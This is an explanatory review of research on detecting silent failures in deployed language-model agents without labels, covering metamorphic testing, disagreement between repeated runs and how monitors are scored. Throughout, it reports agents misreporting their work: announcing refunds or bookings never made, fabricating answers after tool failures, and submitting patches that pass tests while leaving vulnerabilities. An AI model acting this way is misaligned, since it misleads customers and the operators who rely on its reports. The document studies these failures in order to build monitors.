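# Label-free detection of silent failures in deployed language-model agents

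## What is a silent failure, and why is there usually no label to reveal it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command shell. The harness, which is ordinary program code around the model, carries out each tool call and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing the next step. A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its steps, tool results and final answer.

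Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a booking. After a few messages, the agent replies that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database contains no such change. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this example and calls the pattern false success. No tool returned an error and no program crashed. To discover the failure, somebody has to compare the closing message with the database and know what the database should contain. A label is a trusted record of the right answer or of whether a run succeeded.

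A silent failure is a run or a tool result that is wrong or incomplete but raises no error and looks normal. If an agent replies "I could not reach the booking system", the failure is not silent, because the customer knows about it and can call instead.

### Four kinds of silent failure

In an omission, the agent stops early although the goal is still within reach. In a harmful action, the agent puts the goal out of reach, for example by canceling a ticket that nobody can reissue. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to separate the two on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service. They applied the known correct actions to a fresh database to obtain the target state, then searched each failed run for the earliest change after which those same actions no longer led to that state.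 Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change, including about 2% of retail failures and nearly 40% of airline failures. The rest were omissions, which ended in fluent text and often in a polite hand-off to a human. The agents succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, so the proportions might differ for stronger agents.

Fabrication means that the agent asserts a result it never obtained. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks on a real file system, real databases and a local web server, and broke a chosen tool call in one of nine ways. Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the kind of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. When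 the operating system refused access, 15.3% did, and in 78.1% the agent admitted that it had no answer. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value or invented an excuse in 10–25% of cases, and the rate varied with the prompt. There too, the kind of failure mattered, and the outcome depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated that the call had failed.

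In the remaining kind of silent failure, the agent takes a false tool result as true, so it may reason well but from bad data. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, describe an agent that uses an API, an interface through which one program queries another, to ask a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation misnames one filter, so the API ignores the unknown name and counts every sample that meets the other condition. The reply is well formed and carries HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs with plausible mistakes like this, and 11 failed silently on at least one. The counts were up to 691 times too high.

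Agents notice some silent failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated a tool result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where it was an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials where it was a well-formed wrong value. The second figure overstates how well the agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault.

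Fabrication and false tool results are not clearly separate kinds of failure. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, one agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up correctly and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the answer was 48,750. The study counts this as fabrication, though the agent invented nothing and its fault was to accept the rows without question. On partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs where the fault occurred. Because the kinds of failure overlap, rates from different studies cannot simply be added up by kind. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, treats the whole chain of agent, wrapper code, API and tool as the thing that fails.

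### Why deployments lack labels

Unlike a benchmark task, a deployed agent's task comes without a known answer, because nobody has done it yet. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 systems in production or pilot use. Coding agents were a rare case in which the output could be checked quickly, with a compiler and a test suite. Most other agents had no fast automatic signal. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learned of errors through financial losses or delays for patients, long after the run. Teams in regulated fields found no public data to test against, and collecting and labelling their own took months.

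In place of labels, 74% of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to check outputs. That works when there are few outputs, but about a quarter of the surveyed systems served between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day.

For some tasks, the label may never arrive. *From Checker to Forecaster* (2026) deals with model-generated strategic plans, whose outcomes can come late, stay private or go unobserved. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) addresses cases where a science agent proposes a change and tests it, but the experiment is too noisy to show whether the change helped.

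Deployments produce plenty of technical signals, such as status codes, response times and test results. These record whether the software ran rather than whether the answer is right, and sometimes they are wrong even about whether it ran. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an evaluation in which a model rejected one of its settings with an HTTP 400 error. The harness caught and discarded the error, so every task failed after a single model call, but the log still looked plausible.

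It is hard to say how often real incidents stay silent. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 53% of 36 publicly verifiable AI incidents as silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. One example is the Air Canada chatbot that promised a passenger a retroactive bereavement fare the airline did not offer. The preprint has a single author, and its scheme treats some classes of failure as silent by definition, which raises the share.

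### Twenty-two incidents in one production system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) takes the closest look at silent failure in daily operation. Wu runs a personal-assistant agent system that has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends digests and answers over messaging services. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between 9 April and 2 June, 22 incidents reached production, showed healthy readings on every automatic indicator for a time, and ended with a full written analysis.

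Wu sorted them by the mechanism that hid the error:

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A watchdog script never raised its alarm because the production machine ran an older command shell |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three places, none of them the real one, and worked without it for five days |
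| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502" |
| Fabrication from polluted input | 4 | A model turned error messages into an industry analysis |
| Skipped operational step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | Someone built, tested and registered a new daily job, but nobody scheduled it |

In the fabrication case, several causes combined. A malformed character cut a request short, so the model service returned an error. A logging function wrote that error to the channel reserved for data, and a cache stored it as content. The next model in the pipeline, instructed to find themes across the day's notes, received error strings instead. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face hosts AI models), which the system delivered as a routine digest. Redirecting the log output to its proper channel kept the errors out of the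 data.

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, a backup was failing because the operating system was blocking access to the disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the diagnosis recorded that empty result as normal.

A person found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

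Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the earlier configuration and behaviour checks would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks missed the fault because nobody had thought of that type of problem. Checks added afterwards fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring. The study covers one system, and Wu classified the incidents with an AI assistant that also drafted the paper, without independent annotators. The frequencies may not carry over to other systems, but the reason the earlier checks failed probably does, since a check written for a known fault does not test for one that nobody imagined.

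### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents are the favourable case in the survey by Pan and colleagues, but a test suite labels only what it tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) ran seven agent frameworks, all with GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related Python tasks and obtained 1,030 valid runs. The study counted a patch as a silent failure if it parsed, passed the available functional checks and still contained a security weakness. An automatic scanner and a risk score picked out 252 candidates, and manual review confirmed 170 of them.

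In 82 of these (48.2%), the agent left out a protection that the task called for. The study calls this "omission", meaning that a safeguard is missing, though the agent may well have finished its work. In 52 (30.6%), the repair introduced a new weakness, and in 36 (21.2%), the agent attempted a defence that an attacker could get around. One task asked for a repair to code that built a shell command from outside input. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they supplied only harmless input.

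The figure of 170 out of 1,030 should not be read as a failure rate, because Bai and colleagues chose tasks to cover many patterns and, in the last round, looked for rare ones. They also reviewed only the candidates that their tools had flagged, so the count omits weaknesses the tools could not detect. In a reliability test on 35 cases, two raters reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71, which is decent for this sort of coding.

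On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks produced a silent failure with the same type of weakness. These cases account for 107 of the 170 silent failures. The frameworks shared a base model and nearly the same task text, so the study cannot show which of the two was responsible. This matters for any method that relies on comparison, because someone comparing the patches on those tasks could easily have taken their similarity as confirmation that they were correct.

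### How to score a monitor

A monitor reads a run and either flags it or lets it pass. Recall is the share of failed runs that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that failed.

Real rates show how the three interact. In one experiment by Dip and colleagues, a judge (a language model asked to decide whether another model's output is correct) saw the results of a consistency check on the agent's tool. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with an injected fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. Treat a faulted run as a failed run, and suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs in some deployment fail:

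| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Good runs | 132 | 818 | 950 |
| Total | 173 | 827 | 1,000 |

Recall is 41/50, or 82%, and the false-alarm rate is 132/950, or 14%. Precision is 41/173, or 24%, so roughly three of every four alarms are false. If half of all runs failed, the same monitor would have 86% precision. A monitor that does well on a benchmark with many failures can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a system that rarely fails.

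Many monitors give a suspicion score instead of a verdict, and the operator chooses the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, describes such a monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good run, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s_failed > s_good) + ½ · P(s_failed = s_good)

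Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failed run with a good one, and the failed run scores higher in five of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC is based on these pairs, it does not depend on how rare failures are, and so it does not measure precision.

### What "label-free" covers

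A label-free monitor uses no failure labels when it detects. Advani's classifiers don't qualify, because they are trained on runs already marked as false or true successes. Naagarajan and Streif's detector does, although it needs trusted runs, which are past runs known to have succeeded. It scores a new run by its distance from the trusted runs and sets the alarm threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed. An operator can therefore choose an approximate false-alarm rate without having seen any failures. Recall remains unknown, because estimating it requires failed runs that somebody has identified. Someone must also have confirmed from later outcomes that the trusted runs succeeded.

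Other methods need no past runs. Dip and colleagues' count check sends extra queries to the same API and tests whether the numbers add up.

Evaluating any label-free detection method still requires labels. τ-bench scores a run by the final state of its database, Dip and colleagues compute the correct count from data they created, and Kaynar and colleagues use tasks with known answers. Any measured recall or AUROC therefore comes from a setting where the correct outcome was known, and often the researchers had inserted the faults themselves.

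## How can comparing related views reveal an error when nobody knows the right answer?

Software testers had to work without labels long before anyone deployed a language-model agent. To test a program, they run it on an input and consult an oracle, which is any source they can use to check whether the output is right, such as a list of expected results, a slower trusted program, or a person who knows the answer. *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), defines the oracle problem as the situation in which checking an output is impossible or extremely difficult. Sometimes an oracle exists but requires too many resources to use.

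Finding the shortest route on a large map is a standard example. If a program reports a route of 412 km, anyone can check that its roads exist and add up their lengths. Confirming that no other route is shorter would require going through the alternatives, whose number grows exponentially with the number of towns.

### Metamorphic relations

In the technical report *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are consistent. For example, if every road is equally long in both directions, the distance from A to C must equal the distance from C to A, whatever that distance is. A metamorphic relation is a rule like this about how outputs must relate when their inputs are related in a known way.

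The 1998 report includes a route program with one faulty line. When the program finds another way to reach a town, it should keep the shorter of the old and new distances, but it always keeps the new one. Suppose A and B are 1 km apart, B and C are 5 km apart, and A and C are 2 km apart. Starting from A, the program records a distance of 2 km to C, visits B because it is nearest, and then overwrites the 2 with 1 + 5 = 6. Starting from C, it visits A first and reports 2 km. The distance should be the same in both directions, so the tester can tell that the program is wrong without knowing the right distance.

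According to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, one simple relation led testers to more than 100 faults in two popular compilers, GCC and LLVM. Metamorphic testing also revealed new faults in three of seven programs that researchers had studied for twenty years.

For the formal version, let f be the function that a correct program would compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over two or more inputs and their outputs:

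R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

"Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what f is supposed to do. In most cases, the condition on the inputs can stand apart from the condition on the outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, therefore write the relation as an implication:

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

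In the route example, R_in requires two requests on the same map with start and destination swapped, and R_out requires equal distances. A test then takes four steps:

1. Choose an ordinary input x₁, the source input.
2. Transform it into a follow-up input x₂, so that the pair satisfies R_in.
3. Run the program on both inputs.
4. Compare the outputs and report a violation if they do not satisfy R_out.

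Some follow-up inputs also depend on the first output. For example, a tester can split the route that the program returned at a town along the way and request the two halves separately. The two lengths must add up to the original distance.

Relations take less work than labels because, as *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out, somebody has to define a relation only once and can then apply it to any number of inputs, whereas a label covers a single input.

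### Invariance and equivariance checks

An invariance check changes the input in a way that should not matter and tests whether the answer stays the same. If T is the change, the requirement is:

f(T(x)) = f(x)

An equivariance check changes the input on purpose, so that the answer should change by a known amount. If S is the expected change in the answer, the requirement is:

f(T(x)) = S(f(x))

Suppose an agent can read a table showing that a household used 310, 295, 420 and 380 kWh of electricity in January, February, March and April, and a user asks for the highest monthly figure. For an invariance check, the monitor starts a second run with the question "How much electricity did the household use in its busiest month?" Both runs should return 420. If one returns 420 and the other 380, at least one is wrong.

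For an equivariance check, the monitor doubles every figure in a copy of the table and repeats the original question. The largest figure also doubles, so the answer should rise from 420 to 840. If the agent returns 420 again, it has not used the new table, perhaps because it reused a stored result.

The two checks miss different errors. An agent that always returns 420 passes the invariance check but fails the equivariance check. An agent that reads the last row instead of looking for the largest value returns 380 for the original table and 760 for the table with doubled values, so it passes both. Reversing the order of the rows would expose this error, because the last row would then hold 310.

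A relation also has to suit the question. Doubling the data doubles a maximum, a sum or an average. But if the user asks how many months exceeded 400 kWh, doubling the figures changes the correct answer from one to four, and a monitor that checks for two would raise a false alarm.

Sometimes a tester knows only that the answer should change after editing an input, or in which direction it should change. Adding "not" to a statement should change whether it follows from a text, and adding praise to a review should raise its sentiment score. These relations are easier to find than exact ones, but more wrong answers satisfy them.

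### The views open to a monitor

For an agent, the views need not be two outputs of the same program. A monitor can compare several kinds of observation, and they differ in how much they have in common:

| Views compared | What should hold | Error that can show up | What the views still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples: several runs of the same task | The answers match | A random slip in one run | Model, instructions, tools and data |
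| Rewordings of the task | The answers match | A misreading that depends on the wording | Model, tools and data |
| Original and edited data | The answer changes by the known amount | An answer that does not depend on the data | Model and method |
| Linked queries to a tool | The results fit together, as when parts add up to a total | A filter that the tool ignored | The tool and its stored records |
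| Different models | The answers match | A mistake peculiar to one model | Task text, tools and often similar training data |
| The agent's claim and the recorded state | The record contains what the agent claims to have done | A refund that the agent announced but never made | The agent's idea of what the customer wanted |

*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that together use most of these views. SelfCheckGPT, for example, samples several answers to one question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an invented fact. Another method rewords a programming task, has the model write a program for each version, and runs all the programs on the same inputs.

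Two runs of a booking agent may make the same booking but end with differently worded messages, or make different bookings but end with nearly the same message. ReliabilityBench, an agent benchmark in the survey, therefore compares the state of the system after each run and ignores differences in the text.

The 1998 report proposed metamorphic checks for software in live use, provided the follow-up inputs do not modify the production database. Agents make this condition harder to meet, since repeating a refund task could pay the customer twice. A monitor has to use only read-only queries or do the second run in a copy of the environment.

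### What a violation proves and what agreement does not

A metamorphic relation holds for the correct function f, but a tester sees only the outputs of a program P. If P is right on every input in the comparison, its outputs must satisfy the relation. So if they violate it, P is wrong on at least one of those inputs.

A violation of the expected relation between views proves that at least one view is wrong, provided that the relation applies to the inputs and the outputs are compared accurately. In practice, a violation can also mean that one of these conditions failed.

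Randomness further complicates the diagnosis because a language model can answer the same question differently between runs. If the question has only one right answer, two conflicting answers still mean that at least one is wrong, but the rewording may not have caused the conflict. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating each comparison and looking at how often the relation fails, since a single run may be misleading.

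A violation also does not show which view is wrong. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example in *LLMORPH*, a paper about the software behind their larger study. They gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked what geological features glaciers form, telling it to use only the supplied text. The model replied "unknown", which was correct because the sentence does not contain the answer. When the software added random spaces to the input, the model replied "cirque". This result is useful to someone testing the model, but it is a false alarm for an operator who wants to know whether the original answer was right.

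Two answers can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the three-town map also has a fourth town, D, with a 1 km road to C and a 5 km road to A. Starting from A, the faulty program still reports 6 km to C. Starting from C, it now visits D first, overwrites the correct distance of 2 km to A with 1 + 5 = 6 km, and also reports 6 km. Both answers are three times the correct distance.

Another relation still exposes the fault. The shortest route from A to C cannot be longer than a route through B, so a tester can ask the program for the shortest distances from A to B and from B to C. It returns 1 km and 3 km. The 4 km total is less than the 6 km it reported as the shortest distance from A to C. A check can therefore miss a fault that a different relation would expose.

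A language model can repeat the same false statement however the question is worded. Zheng and colleagues call these consistent hallucinations and regard them as a basic limitation of checks that reword the question. Agreement between views is evidence that they are correct only if there is some reason to think they would not all contain the same error. For some errors, one can prove that no comparison of the given views will reveal them.

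### Half a million tests on language models

The main study by Cho and colleagues provides the most data on how this works for language models. They screened 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for tasks that involve reading and writing ordinary language. They implemented 36 of these relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old. The tasks were to answer questions about a text, decide whether one sentence follows from another, score the sentiment of a sentence, and name the relation between two entities, and none of them involved an agent with tools.

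The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest rate came from an equivariance check that swaps two entities in a one-way relationship. After the swap, "parent of", for example, should become "child of".

Because the datasets were labelled, Cho and colleagues could check whether the answer to the source input was right. In about 53% of tests, the answer was right and the relation held. The relation held despite a wrong source answer in 27%, failed despite a right one in 11%, and failed with a wrong one in 10%.

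These shares make it possible to work out how well a violation would serve as an alarm about the source answer. Recall is 10/37, or 27%, and the false-alarm rate is 11/64, or 17%. That is a small difference, and it almost vanishes when one makes the same calculation for each task separately:

| Task | Wrong source answers flagged | Right source answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 13% | 12% |
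| Inference between sentences | 21% | 18% |
| Sentiment | 28% | 27% |
| Relation between entities | 34% | 31% |

The published shares are rounded, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The overall figures look better mainly because the task on relations between entities had both the most wrong answers and the most violations. In question answering, 24% of all source answers were wrong, and the share was the same among tests where the relation held, so passing the check gave no reason to trust an answer more.

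Cho and colleagues did not design their study for this calculation. They wanted to find weaknesses in models, and many of their relations damage the input, for example by deleting or shuffling characters. Such damage tends to cause new errors in the follow-up answer instead of exposing an error in the source answer. Each test also used a single relation, whereas a monitor can combine many views and choose gentler changes. Still, one violated relation is weak evidence about the particular answer an operator wants to check.

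### Where the false positives came from

Cho and colleagues checked a sample of violations by hand to see how many reflected real mistakes. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another. About 60% of the violations (62% in the detailed results) came from real errors by the model, in either the source answer or the follow-up. The rest were false positives, in which the model had made no mistake. In their paper on the software, Cho and colleagues report that the false-positive share varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

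These percentages are shares of violations, so they measure precision, not the false-alarm rate. The sample included at most three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that the models rarely violated counted as much as one they violated often. The share of true errors among all violations may therefore differ from 62%.

False positives most often came from the transformation of the input. A relation can be exact in arithmetic, where squaring a number and squaring its negative must give the same result. But "reword the question without changing its meaning" is only a guideline, and software that follows it can change too much or too little. One relation introduces a misspelling and expects the same answer, but it turned "capital" in a question about the capital of Chile into "apitpul", which a model could reasonably misunderstand.

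Whether a transformation is harmless can also depend on the form of the answer. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should not change the label. The models studied by Cho and colleagues gave numerical sentiment scores, and replacing "great" with "superb" could legitimately raise the score.

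Other false positives arose when the software compared the outputs. For free text, it used a small language model to score the similarity of two answers and treated them as equivalent only above a threshold of 0.8. In question answering, 31% of false positives occurred because the comparison did not match "unknown" with a differently worded reply of the same kind. In the task on relations between entities, 24% occurred because more than one answer was correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gave one answer and then the other had made no mistake. Inference between sentences had no such problem because the models had to choose among three fixed answers, and the software only had to check whether their choices matched.

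Repeating a test removes some false positives but not others. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 tests that had produced a violation and ran each one nine more times with the same inputs. In 62% of cases, the relation failed in at least six of the ten runs, so most violations were not one-off accidents. But among the violations they had checked by hand, only 21% of the true errors recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false positives caused by a bad transformation. These false positives can persist because each run reuses the same badly reworded question. An operator who trusts only persistent violations may therefore discard many real errors and keep the faulty tests.

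The proportion of false positives was similar for all three models, which suggests that it depends more on the relations and the comparison than on the model under test. If so, false positives could make up a larger share of the violations as models improve, unless the transformations and comparisons improve too. Newer models probably make fewer real mistakes, but questions with several correct answers will remain. Better models may also produce better transformations, since Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, one of the models they were testing, for the more complex ones.

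### Relations written by language models

Finding good relations takes time and knowledge of the subject, so researchers have asked language models to write them. Zheng and colleagues report mixed results in their survey. In an early trial on nine systems, Luu and colleagues found that ChatGPT proposed some correct relations, but many of its suggestions were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a larger evaluation on 37 systems, models such as GPT-4 produced many correct relations, including some that human testers had overlooked, but also some that only sounded plausible.

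More guidance seems to help. In one method, a model proposed relations for a program used in the safety design of thermal-hydraulic systems, checked them itself, and revised them after feedback from experts. The method recovered all 44 relations that experts had identified and added 24 more. Because experts took part, this does not show that a model could have found the relations alone.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that automation may replace the shortage of relations with a "validity bottleneck", because a model can write relations faster than anyone can verify them. Invalid relations occur in code as well as in ordinary language. In research on defect-detection tools, many publicly shared transformations that were supposed to preserve a program's behaviour changed it.

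The survey recommends expert review, comparison of proposals from several models, and tests of each candidate relation against specifications or existing test suites before anyone relies on it. An operator could similarly test a relation on tasks where the agent is known to have succeeded. If the relation often fails on those tasks, either it is wrong or the follow-up runs are unreliable, and in both cases it would make a poor alarm. A relation that passes may still be too weak to detect failures, and this test cannot reveal that weakness.

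## Do an agent's repeated or reworded runs show when it is wrong?

Cho and colleagues compared single answers from models without tools. When an agent repeats a task, a monitor can compare the runs' final answers, their paths (the sequence of actions in each run) and their end states (the contents of the databases, calendars and files when each run is over).

### What should match between two runs

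An agent's final messages are easy to collect but rarely match across runs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word, even when the runs had called the same tools in the same order. A monitor that required identical text would flag almost every task.

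Paths match more often, but two different paths can both be right. Suppose a customer wants the cheapest flight from London to Paris. One run searches for flights and books the cheapest. Another searches, looks up the customer's existing itinerary, and then books the same flight. The usual measure of similarity counts how many actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one path into the other, and divides by the length of the longer path:

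similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer path)

Here the two paths have two and three actions and differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, even though the customer gets the same ticket either way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) value stable paths when someone has to audit the process, but advise leaving path stability out of the score for open-ended creative work.

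That leaves the end state. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, expresses the comparison of end states as an action metamorphic relation. This is a pair (φ, ψ), in which φ rewords the task description and ψ states how the two end states should be related. In most of Gupta's relations, the reworded task should have the same outcome:

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

S₀ is the state before the run, S_f is the end state after the original task, and S′_f is the end state after the reworded one. The verifier v returns 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not. If the task is to book Bob the cheapest flight, the verifier checks that he has a confirmed reservation on one particular flight.

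Such a verifier contains the right answer, so Gupta's benchmark needs labels. A label-free monitor would have to compare S_f with S′_f directly, but these can differ even when both runs are good. In one of Yagubyan's tasks, for example, the agent must find a free hour for a colleague between 9 am and 5 pm. If several hours are free, two runs may create different calendar entries that are equally correct.

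### Eight thousand runs on the same 200 questions

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested most directly whether disagreement between runs reveals errors. The agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document and submit an answer. Four models each attempted 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from two paragraphs mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. Mehta set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0.7.

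On average, ten runs of the same question took between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct paths, depending on the model. All four models were more accurate on questions where their runs took few paths:

| Model | Accuracy overall | Distinct paths per ten runs | Accuracy with at most two paths | Accuracy with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
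| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Some of this gap comes from question difficulty, since hard questions cause both more wandering and more errors. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the accuracy of all four models. When difficulty was controlled for, the link between paths and accuracy remained clear for Gemini, became weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. A monitor that only detects hard questions can still be useful, but it gives less information about whether the agent handled a particular question well.

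Mehta next used disagreement to predict whether the most common of the ten answers was wrong. For Gemini, the best predictor was the number of distinct paths. For the other models, it was the entropy of the answers, a measure that is zero when all runs give the same answer and grows as the answers scatter. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision, recall and error rates:

| Model | AUROC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
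|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 54% | 8% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 50% | 17% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 56% | 25% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 64% | 40% | 24% |

These results are well above chance, but the monitor missed between a third and half of the wrong answers. They also somewhat overstate how well it would work without labels, because Mehta reports the best measure for each model and needed labels to identify it. An operator without labels would not know whether to count paths or compare answers.

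Asking the agent how confident it is takes less compute than comparing repeated runs. Mehta ran three of the models five times on each of 100 of the questions and asked them after every run to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Disagreement between runs predicted errors better than stated confidence for all three, with AUROCs of 0.65 against 0.52 for Claude, 0.73 against 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.74 against 0.48 for Llama. Combining the two signals did not improve on disagreement alone.

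### Why the most consistent model gives the weakest signal

Claude had the highest accuracy and the fewest distinct paths, but disagreement among its runs was the worst predictor of errors because it tended to make the same mistake every time. When its most common answer to a question was wrong, its ten runs took at most two paths 61% of the time, compared with 25% for Llama. A monitor that looks for disagreement will therefore often find little of it when Claude is wrong.

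Consistency can rise while accuracy stays the same. In a small test with 20 questions and five runs each, Mehta set the temperature to zero. Claude then took the same path in all five runs of each question, but its accuracy was 85%, the same as at a temperature of 0.7. With Gemini, more than 99% of runs at first followed the same path because the service hosting the model did not fully apply the temperature setting. The runs varied more only after Mehta changed another sampling parameter. An operator could easily have read the initial consistency as a sign of reliability.

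The agreement score, written s(x), is the share of the k runs on task x that give the most common answer:

s(x) = max over answers a of (number of runs that answer a) / k

With few runs, this is a rough estimate of how often the agent would give that answer over many runs. Mehta bounds the error, with 95% probability, at ±0.78 for three runs, ±0.43 for ten and ±0.30 for twenty. The bound is loose, so the real error will usually be smaller. But even a perfect estimate would show only how often the agent repeats an answer, not whether the answer is right. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, score outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs on a task, so an agent that fails every time gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds.

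### Voting, withholding answers and watching the first steps

Returning the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. According to Mehta, the gain was small because the agent does not recover from an early wrong search, so the runs often share an error and the most common answer is wrong.

Withholding the answer unless all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models. Claude's accuracy rose from 81.5% to 87.8%, GPT-5's from 79.6% to 88.1% and Llama's from 73.6% to 87.2%. But the agent answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, and someone would have to handle the rest. About one in eight of the unanimous answers was still wrong. Gemini gained only 1.2 points, although it had the best AUROC in the earlier test. Its wrong answers could be detected from the number of paths, but hardly at all from disagreement over the answer.

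Stopping a bad run early would save more than inspecting it afterwards. Yagubyan found that 60% of the first differences between paths occurred in the first two steps, and recommends comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference. That finding doesn't establish whether an early difference predicts failure, and Mehta tested this and found that it barely does. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5, and its accuracy on those questions was 72% instead of 86%. But the degree of agreement at the second step predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60 across the four models, which is close to chance.

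Mehta also ran the four models on 50 programming tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude again varied least and Llama most, which suggests that consistency is a fairly stable property of a model. But for the full set of 50 tasks, Mehta recorded only how long the runs were and how much their length varied, not which repairs worked. The AUROCs therefore apply only to looking up facts and may not carry over to coding.

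### Tool order and tool arguments

Yagubyan's office tasks are closer to a business agent's work, because the tools can send emails and create calendar events, though only in a simulation. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for the tools' arguments, such as search terms, dates and recipients. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where tool-order similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Differences in arguments were not significantly related to success.

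Two features of the study weaken the first finding. Yagubyan scored a run as correct only if the agent had called a specified set of tools. Skipping one of them made the run a failure and also lowered the similarity of tool order, so part of the correlation follows from the scoring rule. The study also compared combinations of task and model, so the finding shows which tasks are risky for a given model, but not which of the ten runs on a task went wrong.

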